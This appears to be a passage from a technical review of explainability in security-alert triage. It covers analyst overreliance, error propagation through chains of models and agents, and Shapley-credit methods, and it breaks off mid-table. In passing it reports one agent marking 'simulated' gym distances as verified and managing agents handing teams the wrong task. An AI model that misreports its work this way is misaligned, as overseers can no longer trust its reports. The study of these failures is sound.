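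Every participant in this study had an explanation, so the study can't show whether having one helped. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, doesn't report how often the AI was wrong or how often participants followed it when it was wrong. The higher scores could therefore come from better judgement or from more agreement with a good model. The paper measures "trust calibration" with a questionnaire about trust, on which an overconfident analyst would also score highly. Rajhans considers the resulting guidelines preliminary because the study was small.

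*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which information to look at for an alert and uses SHAP to show evidence for and against each type of attack. It doesn't recommend an answer, so users have no verdict to copy. In a test with 13 people who were not SOC analysts, it improved accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time per alert by 24%. Because the assistant also selects the information, these gains can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

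### When an explanation exposes a mistake

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), a study outside security, suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance more when they make an AI's mistakes more obvious. Participants tried to find a way through a maze with an AI's help, and some explanations highlighted where the AI's route went through a wall. The experiment was exploratory and used online volunteers, and anyone who saw the route go through a wall could tell it was wrong.

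Security alerts rarely contain such an obvious contradiction. *PROVEX* (2025) presents a system that explains an intrusion detector's alerts. In one test, the detector flagged some rare but harmless events, and the system accurately explained why. The paper acknowledges that such an explanation may make a false alarm seem justified. It could also reveal the mistake, for example by showing that the detector reacted only to an unusual maintenance task. But the analyst has to know that the maintenance was scheduled, so the interface should show the maintenance calendar beside the explanation. The SOC that Moosmann and colleagues studied had this kind of information, but analysts often failed to find it in time.

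Technical training may not keep people from relying too much on explanations. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) cites a survey in which a large proportion of data scientists tended to trust explanation tools too much. It adds that people often take charts from methods such as SHAP at face value, and that model developers more readily accept explanations that match their existing beliefs.

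### Explanations for triage, investigation and review

None of these experiments tested which explanations suit which analyst tasks, so recommendations must rest largely on what analysts ask for. Rastogi and colleagues interviewed nine junior analysts who triage alerts, 11 analysts who investigate incidents, and four senior analysts or threat hunters, who search for attacks that alerts missed.

For triage, a few facts the analyst can check are probably more useful than a paragraph of reasons. The payroll alert could read: "New country and large transfer. Neither alone would have locked the account. Travel calendar: no trip booked." The middle sentence is a counterfactual, and the last adds information the model may not have had. Rajhans recommends written rationales as the main explanation for junior analysts, but the novices in that study were the ones who trusted the rationales too much.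 Showing juniors the facts first and the rationale on request would be safer.

Analysts could also record their own verdict before they see the model's. Singh and colleagues cite research in which delaying an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance, but may also have led experienced people to ignore good advice. The delay takes time, so a SOC might use it only for a sample of the alerts that the model recommends closing. Those alerts are the ones to sample because, in Bono's trial, only wrong "not malicious" verdicts significantly raised analysts' error rate.

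An investigator has more time and needs to know how several alerts fit together. The investigators Rastogi and colleagues interviewed wanted an account that linked alerts across machines and attack steps. Eriksson and Grov's interviewees also asked for earlier analyses of the same type of alert and for the position of the sensor, which determines what traffic it can see.

A connected story can easily go beyond the evidence, as one does in Rastogi and colleagues' own paper. Three log entries record one failed password, a switch to the administrator account and an outgoing connection. The paper's model explanation describes these as a break-in by repeated password guessing, followed by a possible theft of data. It also classifies the sequence as use of the Windows command shell, although the account-switching command is from Unix-like systems. If each claim in the story had to link to a log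 entry, the investigator would see that only one failed password supports the "repeated guessing".

Detailed feature attributions are more useful in a review after an incident than in triage, because analysts know more about what happened and have time to test the attributions on the model itself. Senior analysts and those who write reports told Rastogi and colleagues that they needed explanations they could trace and reproduce, which requires knowing the model version and settings behind each one.

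Reviewers may also ask what the analyst saw before acting. Rajhans suggests recording which explanations the analyst opened and treats this record as evidence of due diligence. But a click shows only that the explanation was on her screen. A note of what she checked, such as a call to the payroll clerk, would be better evidence that she had questioned the verdict.

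## Why is a chain of models harder to explain than a single model?

An explanation of a model attributes its output to its inputs. In a chain, some of those inputs come from other black-box models, so the explanation can be correct and still leave out the reasons an analyst needs.

Suppose somebody logs in to the payroll clerk's account from a new country at an odd hour, and a large transfer of files then leaves her laptop. Three models handle the alert:

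| Model | What it reads | How it scores | Score for this alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity model | the login | 0.6 for a new country, plus 0.3 for an odd hour | 0.9 |
| Host model | activity on the laptop | 0.8 for a large transfer | 0.8 |
| Triage model | the other two scores | half of each | 0.85 |

An attribution method applied to the triage model, with scores of zero as the baseline, returns "identity score 0.45, host score 0.40". Both numbers are exactly right, and occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give them because this model only adds up its inputs. But the analyst can't check an identity score against the clerk's travel calendar. To do that, the analyst needs the country and the hour, which are inputs to the previous stage. Some methods can trace the attribution back to those inputs, but they need more than the triage model.

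This chain is also much simpler than a real one. Its formulas are known, its models always run in the same order, and nobody changes them.

### What the hand-overs leave out

Suppose the identity model also adds 0.3 for an unfamiliar device. A score of 0.6 can then come from a new country, or from an odd hour combined with an unfamiliar device. The triage model receives 0.6 in both cases, so it returns the same verdict, and any method that explains the triage model, however good, has to return the same explanation. The analyst would want to know which it was, because a business trip would account for a new country but not for an unfamiliar device at 3 a.m. in the clerk's home town.

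Some stages discard even more by applying a threshold. Suppose the identity model passes on its score only if it is at least 0.7, and otherwise outputs zero. A daytime login from a new country scores 0.6, so the triage model receives a zero, just as it would for a login from the clerk's own desk. With the large transfer, the triage score is 0.4 instead of 0.7. If the SOC escalates only alerts that score at least 0.6, it closes this one, and the explanation attributes nothing to the identity score. Gradients don't reveal the near miss either. Raising the identity score from 0.6 to 0.65 doesn't change the triage model's input, so the gradient is zero, although an identity score of 0.7 would have reversed the decision. If an intruder stays just below the threshold of every stage, the last stage receives only zeros.

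Agents can lose information when they rephrase it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 10 of the 59 failed runs from one system, the managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, and the team answered that instead. An accurate account of the team's reasoning would explain its answer without revealing that it had been given the wrong question. Claude, a language model, classified these failures, and the researchers have only partly checked its classifications against human labels.

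### How errors add up

Suppose a chain has five stages, each stage is right 95% of the time, and any wrong stage makes the final result wrong. If the errors are independent, the chain is right in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of cases.

This figure depends on the stages failing independently. The chain is right 95% of the time if all five stages fail on the same 5% of cases, but only 75% of the time if no two stages fail on the same case. A team that has only tested the stages separately therefore doesn't know how accurate the chain is.

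The calculation also assumes that no stage corrects an earlier one. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an agent that receives a wrong answer may pass it on or correct it, and an agent that receives a right answer may replace it with a wrong one. If pₖ is the probability that stage k is right, then

pₖ₊₁ = c × pₖ + r × (1 − pₖ)

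where c is the chance that a stage keeps a right answer right and r is the chance that it corrects a wrong one. With c = 0.95 and no corrections, the fifth stage is right 77% of the time, as before. If each stage corrects half of the wrong answers it receives, the figure rises to 91%. Real values of c and r vary with the models and the task, and Ganguly and colleagues worked only with small models, of up to four billion weights.

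Adding a stage can make decisions less accurate. In one of the triage designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the agent reviewed its own decision before submitting it. The review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

Overlapping errors are most harmful when one stage is supposed to check another. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. If both miss the same attacks, they still miss 10%, and the second check only makes the system look safer.

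In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a shared error reduces accuracy. They arranged agents in six ways, including a sequence, a debate and a vote, and asked them questions that require facts from several documents. In some runs they put a factual error into the material that all the agents shared, and in others they gave it to a single agent. The shared error reduced average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the language model, while the single agent's error reduced it by about 2 to 4. The largest model was the most accurate without the error, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

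So these systems mostly withstood an error in one place but not an error that reached every agent. A SOC could have the second kind of error if a firewall's clock is wrong and every model reads its logs. The login would then appear to every model to have come at an odd hour, and the hour would be listed as a reason in the explanation of each stage, but this agreement would not be evidence that the hour was right.

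### When a repair makes the result worse

Developers usually train a later stage on the actual output of the earlier ones, including their mistakes. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls the result entanglement and summarises it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, the model may start using all its other inputs differently, so nobody can improve one part in isolation.

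Suppose the identity model has a faulty clock and treats every login as if it came at an odd hour. This adds 0.3 to the score of every daytime login. The triage model, trained on these scores, learns to subtract 0.15 from its result. A daytime login from a new country, followed by a large transfer, then scores

0.45 + 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.70

and the SOC escalates it. When an engineer repairs the clock, the same login scores

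0.30 + 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.55

and the SOC closes it. Neither model looks faulty if the engineer examines it alone. The identity model now scores the login correctly, and the triage model hasn't changed. Sculley and colleagues warn that when several models correct one another in this way, a system can reach an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse.

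An experiment with image captions shows how hard it is to assign blame in such a system. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a chain of three models. A detector lists the objects and activities in a picture and scores each one. A language model, which doesn't receive the picture, turns the list into 500 possible captions. A ranking model then compares the captions with the picture and picks one.

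To find out which model most needed improvement, the researchers used people to imitate better models:

1. Paid online workers rated the captions for 1,000 pictures.
2. Other tasks asked workers to correct one model's output, for example by deleting a kite from the detector's list and adding an umbrella.
3. The researchers put the corrected output back into the chain and ran the remaining models.
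4. Workers rated the new captions.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Objects in the detector's list | 69.1% |
| Activities in the detector's list | 57.1% |
| Both objects and activities | 68.0% |
| The language model's sentences | 59.3% |
| The ranking | 73.6% |
| All three models' output | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the ranking helped more. Correcting the activities didn't help, because the language model often couldn't form a sensible sentence from the right words, producing captions such as "A woman holding an office". The drop from 57.8% to 57.1% was only seven pictures and could be chance, but individual cases show that a repair can do harm. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses on a keyboard, the chain produced the caption "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer".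 Workers removed the computer, which wasn't in the picture, and confirmed the glasses. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, probably because people wear glasses much more often than teddy bears do.

Another caption read "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the picture contained no blender. The detector had listed one with a low score of 0.57, the language model had written an odd sentence about it, and the ranking model had chosen that sentence despite the score. Any of the three models could have prevented the mistake, so it can't be blamed on just one. A SOC would face the same difficulty if an identity model slightly overrated the risk of a login, a host model slightly overrated the risk of a transfer, and a triage model gave too much weight to both.

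### Agents that repeat one another

One agent can pass a false claim to the next, which may treat it as established. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inserted a single false claim into groups of cooperating agents and counted how many agents came to state or rely on it. By the last round, an average of 82% to 100% did so, depending on how the group was connected.

The researchers describe the spread with a formula borrowed from models of contagion. If k of the agents whose messages an agent reads already rely on the claim, the chance that it adopts the claim in the next round is

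1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

where β is the chance that one such message is enough. Their estimates of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92. Even at 0.37, an agent that receives the claim from three others adopts it with a probability of 75%. The estimated chance that an agent abandoned the claim again in any round was at most 2.5%.

A final report may show four agents agreeing on a conclusion that three of them took from the fourth. Suppose the first agent guesses from a computer's name that it is a test server. The second writes that activity on test servers is usually harmless, and the last closes the alert as "routine activity on a test server". The last agent's rationale may be faithful, since the agent did rely on that description, but it doesn't show that the description began as a guess. Xie and colleagues add that each restatement can change the wording, which makes the claim harder to trace by searching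 for it.

Errors of this kind often start early. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original fault typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through and passed through five recorded steps before the failure became visible. An explanation of only the last step would usually miss the original fault.

### Routes that agents choose as they go

Changing an input and comparing the scores works for the three-model chain because the same models always run in the same order. An agent that chooses its own searches may do something entirely different when its input changes.

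Suppose a triage agent reads "login from a new country", looks in the travel calendar, finds a booked trip and closes the alert. To measure the influence of the country, an analyst deletes it from the alert and runs the agent again. With no country to check against the calendar, the agent searches the laptop's logs instead, finds a large transfer and escalates the alert. The booking made the alert look safer, and the agent found it only because of the new country, but this test attributes the effect to the country itself.

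An agent can also take too many routes to test them all. One that runs four out of ten possible searches, in any order, has 5,040 routes (10 × 9 × 8 × 7), and a real agent writes its own searches instead of picking them from a list. If the software chooses the model's words partly at random, two runs on the same alert may also differ. The record of one run can show what the agent did, but not what it would have done with a slightly different alert.

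Even that record may contain little evidence. Tsegai and colleagues found that the agents searched about as often before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, but in four of the five designs the searches before a dismissal retrieved fewer records.

### Models from several suppliers

A SOC may buy its identity, host and triage models from three companies. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes a similar arrangement in lending, where a bank's model may use a credit score calculated by another company's model. Methods that treat the whole system as one black box need access to every model in it, which the companies can't give because their models are proprietary. In the SOC, an analyst who wants to replace a login's new country with a familiar one needs the identity model's supplier to score the invented login.

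Suppliers also update their models at different times. If three suppliers each release a new version every month, the chain changes up to 36 times a year. An explanation calculated today for last month's alert may describe a different chain from the one that produced the alert.

Sculley and colleagues warn that even improving an input can harm a model that has adapted to the old version. They suggest keeping a fixed version of the input until the team has tested the new one, but acknowledge that the fixed version can become out of date. This problem is probably worse in security than elsewhere, because an old detector may not recognise new attacks.

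The team may not know every link in the chain. When a model writes its results to a shared log, other teams can build systems that use them without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call these systems "undeclared consumers", and they can create feedback loops. Suppose the triage model records its closed alerts in the SIEM, and the identity model later uses those records to learn which logins are normal. Each time the triage model closes an alert about a login from a certain country, the identity model learns to score logins from that country a little lower, which makes the next alert more likely to be closed too. An explanation of a single decision would show the low identity score but not the months of earlier decisions that lowered it.

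### When a chain is easier to inspect

Chen and colleagues call a series of models "inherently harder to explain compared to a single model", but they don't test this claim. It is plausible if the chain is being compared with one of its own stages. But a SOC may instead be choosing between the chain and one large network that reads the login and laptop data directly. That network would return only a score of 0.85. The chain may be easier to inspect, because it shows an identity score of 0.9 and a host score of 0.8, and an engineer can test each model separately.

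Ordinary software can be checked one step at a time. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of a program that prepares a tax return by calculating the taxable income, then calculating the deductions, and then writing the text. If the return is wrong, someone can check each step against the tax rules. If the deductions follow correctly from a wrong income figure, the fault is in the income step. Fixing that step may expose a mistake that already existed in another step.

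A machine-learning model's output can't be checked against written rules. Kästner and colleagues note that developers use these models precisely because nobody can write the rules down. No rule determines whether a new country should score 0.6 or 0.4. If the triage verdict is wrong, an engineer could equally well blame the identity model for scoring the country too high or the triage model for giving that score too much weight.

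The chain is easier to inspect when its models pass on facts that a person can check without the model. If the identity model passed on "new country, odd hour" instead of 0.9, the analyst could compare both facts with the login record, and an explanation of the triage model could name them. In the caption experiment, workers could correct the detector's list because it consisted of ordinary words rather than several hundred internal numbers. Nushi and colleagues state that their method requires output that people can interpret.

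A record in plain English doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an error. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those. One verifying agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. The study covers only failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents use such evidence in time. It does show that a human investigator could often have found the error in the record, which is an advantage over a single large network. But the investigator would need time to read it. The researchers left out seven runs with records longer than 200,000 characters because, they said, no person or model reads that much in one pass.

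The messages between agents may also omit the cause of a result, even when all of them are available and readable. The rationale an agent gives to an analyst or the next agent can leave out the line that led to its verdict. The software that connects the agents can also affect the result. In 25 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written, so reading every message would not reveal where the answer came from.

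## How can an explanation be carried back through a chain?

When the models in a chain pass numbers to one another, an analyst can trace credit for the final score back to the original data. Chen and colleagues, who described the bank that relies on another company's credit score, developed a general method for this. They first called it DeepSHAP, then renamed it G-DeepSHAP because an older method for single neural networks is also called DeepSHAP. The method starts with the last model and divides credit for the final score among that model's inputs. If an input came from an earlier model, the method divides that input's credit among the earlier model's inputs, and so on back to the original data.

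### The rescale rule

In the payroll chain, where the identity model adds 0.6 for the new country and 0.3 for the odd hour, the method works as follows, again with scores of zero as the baseline:

1. Explain the triage model, which takes half of each score. The identity score contributed 0.45 to the total of 0.85, and the host score contributed 0.40.
2. Explain the identity model. The country accounts for two thirds of its score of 0.9, and the hour for one third.
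3. Divide the identity score's 0.45 in the same proportion, which gives the country 0.30 and the hour 0.15.
4. Do the same for the host score. The transfer is its only input, so it gets the whole 0.40.

Chen and colleagues call this the generalised rescale rule. Let h₁ to hₖ be the models in order, and let fᵢ(x) be the output of the first i models for the case x. The baseline is x′. The rule is then

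ψₖ = φ(hₖ)

ψᵢ = φ(hᵢ) × [ψᵢ₊₁ / (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′))]

φ(hᵢ) is a table of how much each input of model i contributed to each of its outputs. ψᵢ lists the credit that each of those inputs gets for the final score. The square bracket is the credit per unit of change in a hand-over. For the identity score it is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5, so an input that added 0.6 to that score earns 0.30. If a hand-over is the same as on the baseline, the divisor is zero and the rule sets the bracket to zero.

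Any attribution method can supply φ if its credits sum to the change in the model's output. Chen and colleagues use an exact formula for linear models, a version of SHAP for decision trees and DeepLIFT for neural networks, so a chain can contain all three kinds of model.

This condition also guarantees that the credits at every stage sum to the change in the final score. The contributions to a hand-over, divided by the change in that hand-over, are shares that sum to 1, so the rule passes back all of the hand-over's credit. The total at the last model is therefore preserved at each earlier stage, back to the original inputs. In the payroll chain, the credits sum to 0.85 both at the last model (0.45 + 0.40) and at the original inputs (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.40).

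Credits for the outputs that one model passes to the next can be informative too. In one test, Chen and colleagues trained five neural networks to predict deaths from health data and fed their predictions to an ensemble of decision trees. The explanation of the ensemble showed that a high prediction from one of the two best networks lowered the final prediction. Credits for only the original inputs, such as age and blood pressure, would not have revealed this.

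The rule calculates credits against one baseline at a time and then averages them over many baselines. Chen and colleagues tested the benefit of this averaging on photographs of dark objects. Black pixels got almost no credit when the baseline was an all-black picture, because they did not differ from it, but they got a large share when the baselines were 1,000 random photographs.

### A correct total with the wrong credits

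Chen and colleagues prove that the rule gives exact Shapley values when every model in the chain is linear. Adding a single threshold can make the values inexact. Suppose the identity model's supplier adds a step that changes scores of 0.5 or more to 1 and lower scores to 0. The alert's total then rises to 0.5 + 0.40 = 0.90.

| Input | Credit under the rescale rule | Exact Shapley value for the whole chain |
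|---|---|---|
| New country | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Odd hour | 0.17 | 0 |
| Large transfer | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The new country scores 0.6, which passes the threshold on its own. The odd hour scores only 0.3, which is too low to pass alone and makes no difference when the country is also new. The hour therefore has no effect on the final score, and its Shapley value is zero. The rescale rule still gives the hour credit because it calculates the identity score's total contribution and then splits it in proportion to what each input added before the threshold. An analyst who reads "hour: 0.17" may spend time finding out whether the clerk often works at night, although a login at noon would have received the same 0.90.

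The credits also depend on where one model ends and the next begins. If the supplier treats the scoring and the threshold as one model and calculates its Shapley values exactly, the country gets the full 0.50, even though the chain still returns the same score for every possible login. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may violate "implementation invariance", the requirement that systems that behave identically receive identical explanations.

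The rule can fail even in a linear chain, because the proof divides by the change in each hand-over, and that change can be zero. Suppose the identity model subtracts 0.6 for a company-owned device. A daytime login from a new country on such a device then scores 0, the same as the baseline, so the rule gives neither feature any credit. The exact values are +0.30 for the country and −0.30 for the device. Averaging over many baselines makes such ties less common.

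The rule is unnecessary if the last model only adds up weighted scores, because Shapley values then combine with the same weights. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) uses this property to explain an electricity demand forecast that combines two neural networks. The payroll triage model is also a weighted sum, so if each supplier explains its own model exactly, including its threshold, the SOC only has to halve the results.

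*Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) describes a malware detector that merges explanations in a similar way. Several neural networks each read a map of the routes a program can take through its code, and a final network combines their verdicts. An explanation method scores the routes for each earlier network, and the researchers average these scores using the final network's attention weights. But the final network does more than add the verdicts together, and attention weights are not Shapley values, so the merged scores may not add up to the change in the final verdict.

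### A bank, a fraud score and a credit score

Chen and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated lending chain. The data came from homeowners who had applied for a line of credit against their house, and the models predicted whether they would repay. Chen and colleagues divided the 22 features among three models:

- A "fraud" model, made of decision trees, read three features about when the applicant had opened accounts.
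- A "credit" model, a neural network, read nine features about past payments and accounts.
- A bank model, also made of decision trees, read the other ten features and the two scores.

The names describe the companies that the models stand for, since the researchers trained both of the earlier models to predict repayment risk.

When the researchers explained the bank model alone, the fraud and credit scores came out as extremely important, but an applicant can't act on that. When they traced this importance back through the models that produced the scores, they found that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment.

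In the second finding, a low number of months since a missed payment counted in the applicant's favour, although one would expect a recent missed payment to count against her. Perhaps the data use a special low value for people who never missed a payment. The explanation can't confirm this, but someone who saw only "credit score" would not have noticed the discrepancy.

The researchers compared their rule with LIME and with two methods that estimate Shapley values by sampling, KernelSHAP and IME. All three need access to every model in the chain. The test replaced the five features with the highest credit by average values and measured how far the final score moved, then did the same for the five features with the most negative credit. The rule did about as well as KernelSHAP and IME and was several orders of magnitude faster. It did much better than LIME and was about ten times as fast.

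This kind of test can miss wrong credits. In the payroll chain with the threshold, the rescale rule and the exact values both rank the country and the transfer as the top two inputs. Removing those two reduces the score to zero, so the test would not distinguish the two explanations, even though the rescale rule wrongly gives credit to the hour.

This method would appeal to a SOC mainly because the companies don't have to share their models. The bank would explain its model and send each company the credit for its score. Each company would divide that credit among its features and send the result back. A SOC could do the same with the suppliers of its identity and host models.

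Chen and colleagues require that the owners cooperate and use consistent baselines. Suppose the SOC compares the alert with a daytime login from the clerk's own country, while the identity supplier compares it with a night-time login from that country. The supplier then finds no difference in the hour and assigns all 0.45 to the country. The credits still sum to 0.85, so the SOC would not notice the mismatch. The companies also have to exchange a separate credit for each baseline, because the rule averages over the baselines only at the end. With the 100 baselines used in the lending experiment, they would exchange 100 numbers per score for each alert.

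The experiment does not show whether competing companies would cooperate, because one research team trained all three models. A SOC couldn't verify a supplier's answer without access to the supplier's model. A supplier that wanted to hide a shortcut could return any set of credits with the right sum.

Chen and colleagues recommend the rule for debugging and for finding things to study more closely. They say that for high-stakes decisions it may be better to run an exact method in full or use interpretable models, but that neither is feasible in many chains with several owners. A SOC that locks people's accounts is in this position, so it should treat the credits as suggestions about what to check.

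### Following credit past the last model

The last stage can be a formula instead of a model. Chen and colleagues added a formula for the prediction error, so the credits showed which features made a prediction wrong. They tested this on a model that predicted deaths from a US health survey, after changing body weight from kilograms to pounds in two of the survey's later rounds. The error credits clearly exposed the change for people who had died, but not for survivors, because the model treated a higher weight as protective and so predicted their survival more confidently. A SOC could use the same technique on confirmed alerts to detect, for example, that a new firewall reports times in a different time zone.

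*From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu, 2026) traces credit through a longer series of formulas. A model decides how much of each share to hold. Those holdings determine how much the portfolio trades, what it earns, how much its returns vary and finally its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. At each step, the researchers multiply by the local sensitivity, which is how much a small change in one quantity would alter the next.

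Over hundreds of yearly results for individual features, these credits correlated with estimated Shapley values at about 0.76 for an ensemble of decision trees and 0.90 for a neural network. That is close enough to be useful on average, but a single feature's credit could be far off. Only about 10% of the credits were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

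Liang and colleagues then used the credits to give more influence to features that had helped in earlier years and less to those that had hurt. This raised the neural network's Sharpe ratio after trading costs from 0.575 to 0.825 over 2006–2024 without retraining, mainly by cutting trading by about half. Some features had raised returns before costs but lowered them after costs, because they caused so many trades. Attributing the model's output to its features could not have shown this. Similarly, a SOC might find that a feature catches a few more attacks but adds too many hours of investigation.

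### Other ways to explain a chain

Other methods need different kinds of access and answer different questions. The table applies them to the payroll alert with the threshold.

| Method | What the team learns | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale rule | Country 0.33, hour 0.17, transfer 0.40 | An explanation from each model's owner |
| Queries to the whole chain | Country 0.50, hour 0, transfer 0.40 | Permission to run every model on invented data |
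| Changing one hand-over | With an identity score of 0, the total falls to 0.40 | The later models only |
| Tracing training data | Which old records made the model more or less accurate | The training data and the code that prepared them |

One can explain a chain by querying all of it as a single black box. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, did this for a system that predicts loan defaults, in which five models feed a small neural network. They put all six inside one function and applied SHAP and LIME to it. They argued that explaining only one of the earlier models would describe a model that does not make the decision.

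Their system has 17 inputs, which give 131,072 combinations for each baseline, so they estimated the Shapley values from samples. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that calculating Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large model. In Pratama and Tseng's results, SHAP and LIME shared 80% of their ten most important features, but their rankings matched much less closely. The rank correlation was 0.43, which could have arisen by chance.

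They then gave the four strongest features of each case to a small language model (2.7 billion weights), which wrote a short rationale. In one audited case, the rationale described three of the four features as raising the risk when, according to the attributions, they lowered it. This is only one case from a small model, but the error occurred even though the prompt restricted what the model could mention. Checking the rationale against the signs of the attributions would have caught it.

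In security, *SDNGuardStack* (2026) uses SHAP to estimate how much each feature of the network traffic influences an intrusion detector built from several models. The most influential feature was "Flow ID", an identifier for a connection, and the sender's port and address also ranked near the top. The paper concludes that the analysis makes the detector more interpretable. But such an identifier carries little information about what an attack does, and a detector that depends on it may have memorised which connections in the recording were malicious, like the detector that recognised one laboratory computer. The explanation is most useful as a reason to retrain without those features and test again.

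When the team can't run the whole chain, it can still change a value that one model passes to the next and run the remaining models. Replacing the identity score with 0 lowers the payroll alert to 0.40, below the SOC's escalation threshold of 0.6. The SOC can therefore tell, without the supplier's help, that the verdict depended on the identity model. This test doesn't show whether the country or the hour was responsible for the identity score.

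The replacement also has to be a value that could occur. After the threshold, the identity model can only return 0 or 1, so a test with 0.7 doesn't match any real login. If one neural network passes several hundred internal numbers to another, almost any invented set of values is impossible, so it is safer to copy the numbers from a real, harmless case. Changing one score can also mislead if several models use the same faulty log, since the other scores will still reflect the error.

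*ShapleyPipe* (2025) gives credit to whole steps instead of features. It treats the steps that prepare data for a model as players and calculates how much each one adds to the quality of the result at each position. The credits sum to the expected quality of the whole pipeline. In triage, such a calculation could give negative credit to a self-review step that spoils more decisions than it corrects.

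The cause of a bad verdict may also lie in the training data. Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*, present DataScope, which looks for the records that made a model less accurate or less fair. Suppose a company's list of machines wrongly describes a payroll laptop as a test computer, and the software that prepares the training data copies this description into 500 old alerts. The fault is one line in the list, but the model learned from 500 rows. DataScope proceeds as follows:

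1. It records which original entries each training row came from. A row that combines an alert with an entry from the machine list exists only if both are present.
2. It replaces the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by looking at the most similar training cases.
3. It calculates each original entry's Shapley value, the average change in accuracy when that entry joins a subset of the others.

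The replacement in step 2 avoids retraining the model on an enormous number of subsets. Karlaš and colleagues report that DataScope runs up to 10,000 times as fast as methods based on random sampling and finds faulty data about as well or better. However, the credits are calculated for the substitute, and the real model may have learned something else from the same rows. DataScope is also limited to data preparation followed by one model. In the payroll chain, a wrong label in the identity model's training data would affect the triage model only through a retrained identity model, and DataScope's record of rows doesn't describe that model.

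### Passing the reasons forward

A chain can also pass explanations forward along with the scores. *XStacking* (2025) describes a chain of models as a "nested black-box structure" and gives the last model the Shapley values of the earlier ones as additional inputs. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses a second model to estimate how uncertain an intrusion detector's prediction is, and that model's inputs include the original features and the detector's SHAP values.

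In the payroll chain, the triage model would then receive "country 0.6, hour 0.3" with the score of 0.9. It could tell apart two logins that have the same score for different reasons. But the explanations would now affect the verdict, so if the attribution method is unstable, the same login could get a different verdict on a second run. An explanation of the triage model would also assign credit to the country's attribution, and the analyst would have to work out what that credit means.

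### Why these methods don't work simply for agents

The rescale rule divides by the difference between what one model passes to the next and a baseline. If the model passes on a score of 0.9 and the baseline is 0, the difference is 0.9. The rule can't be applied directly to a message such as "The login looks unusual, but the clerk may be travelling", because text can't be subtracted and there is no obvious neutral message to use as the baseline. A team could convert the text into numbers, but its explanation would then cover the conversion too.

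Querying the whole chain also becomes difficult, because text has no simple baseline value to substitute, as a country code does. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) describes a language model's inputs and outputs by abstract features, and points out that one cannot mask such a feature and query the model again. For example, an email can be made to sound less urgent in many ways, each of which may also change something else. The rewritten email may also lead the agent to run different searches.

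A team can delete a sentence from one agent's message and credit that sentence with the resulting change in the probability of the next agent's verdict. To carry the credit back another stage, the team would have to find out which inputs made the earlier agent write the sentence. It could change an input and measure the probability of those exact words again, but an agent might express the same idea in dozens of ways. If the probability falls, the agent may have dropped the idea or only phrased it differently.

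A SOC that rents a language model can rarely trace a verdict to the training data, because it normally has no access to the text the model learned from.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a preprint, offers a proof that some chains defeat every method that only changes inputs and observes outputs. The proof constructs a chain in which each stage usually takes a claim from a retrieved document, but with probability ε takes it from the model's memory and presents it in the same form. An agent might write "this address belongs to a known scanner" after checking a list or because it remembers something similar from training. If the two kinds of claim look identical, the method can't tell which it has received, and over k stages it makes at least one wrong attribution with a probability of at least

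1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε = 5% and five stages, this is about 23%. It is a worst case, because in the proof the two sources can't be distinguished at any stage. An investigator with a record of what each agent retrieved would have more information than the proof allows.

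## When a chain of agents fails, can the faulty step be found?

In the most realistic tests so far, automatic methods identify the right agent in about two thirds of failed runs and the right step in about one third. This task, called failure attribution, is to find the stage and step at which a failed run went wrong. It is simpler than dividing credit among the inputs, because the answer is a single step instead of a number for every input. It also works on text, which credit-sharing methods can't handle because they rely on subtraction.

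### The earliest mistake that mattered

Suppose somebody logs in to the payroll clerk's account from Lisbon, and a large transfer of files follows. Five agents handle the alert:

| Step | Agent | What it read | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
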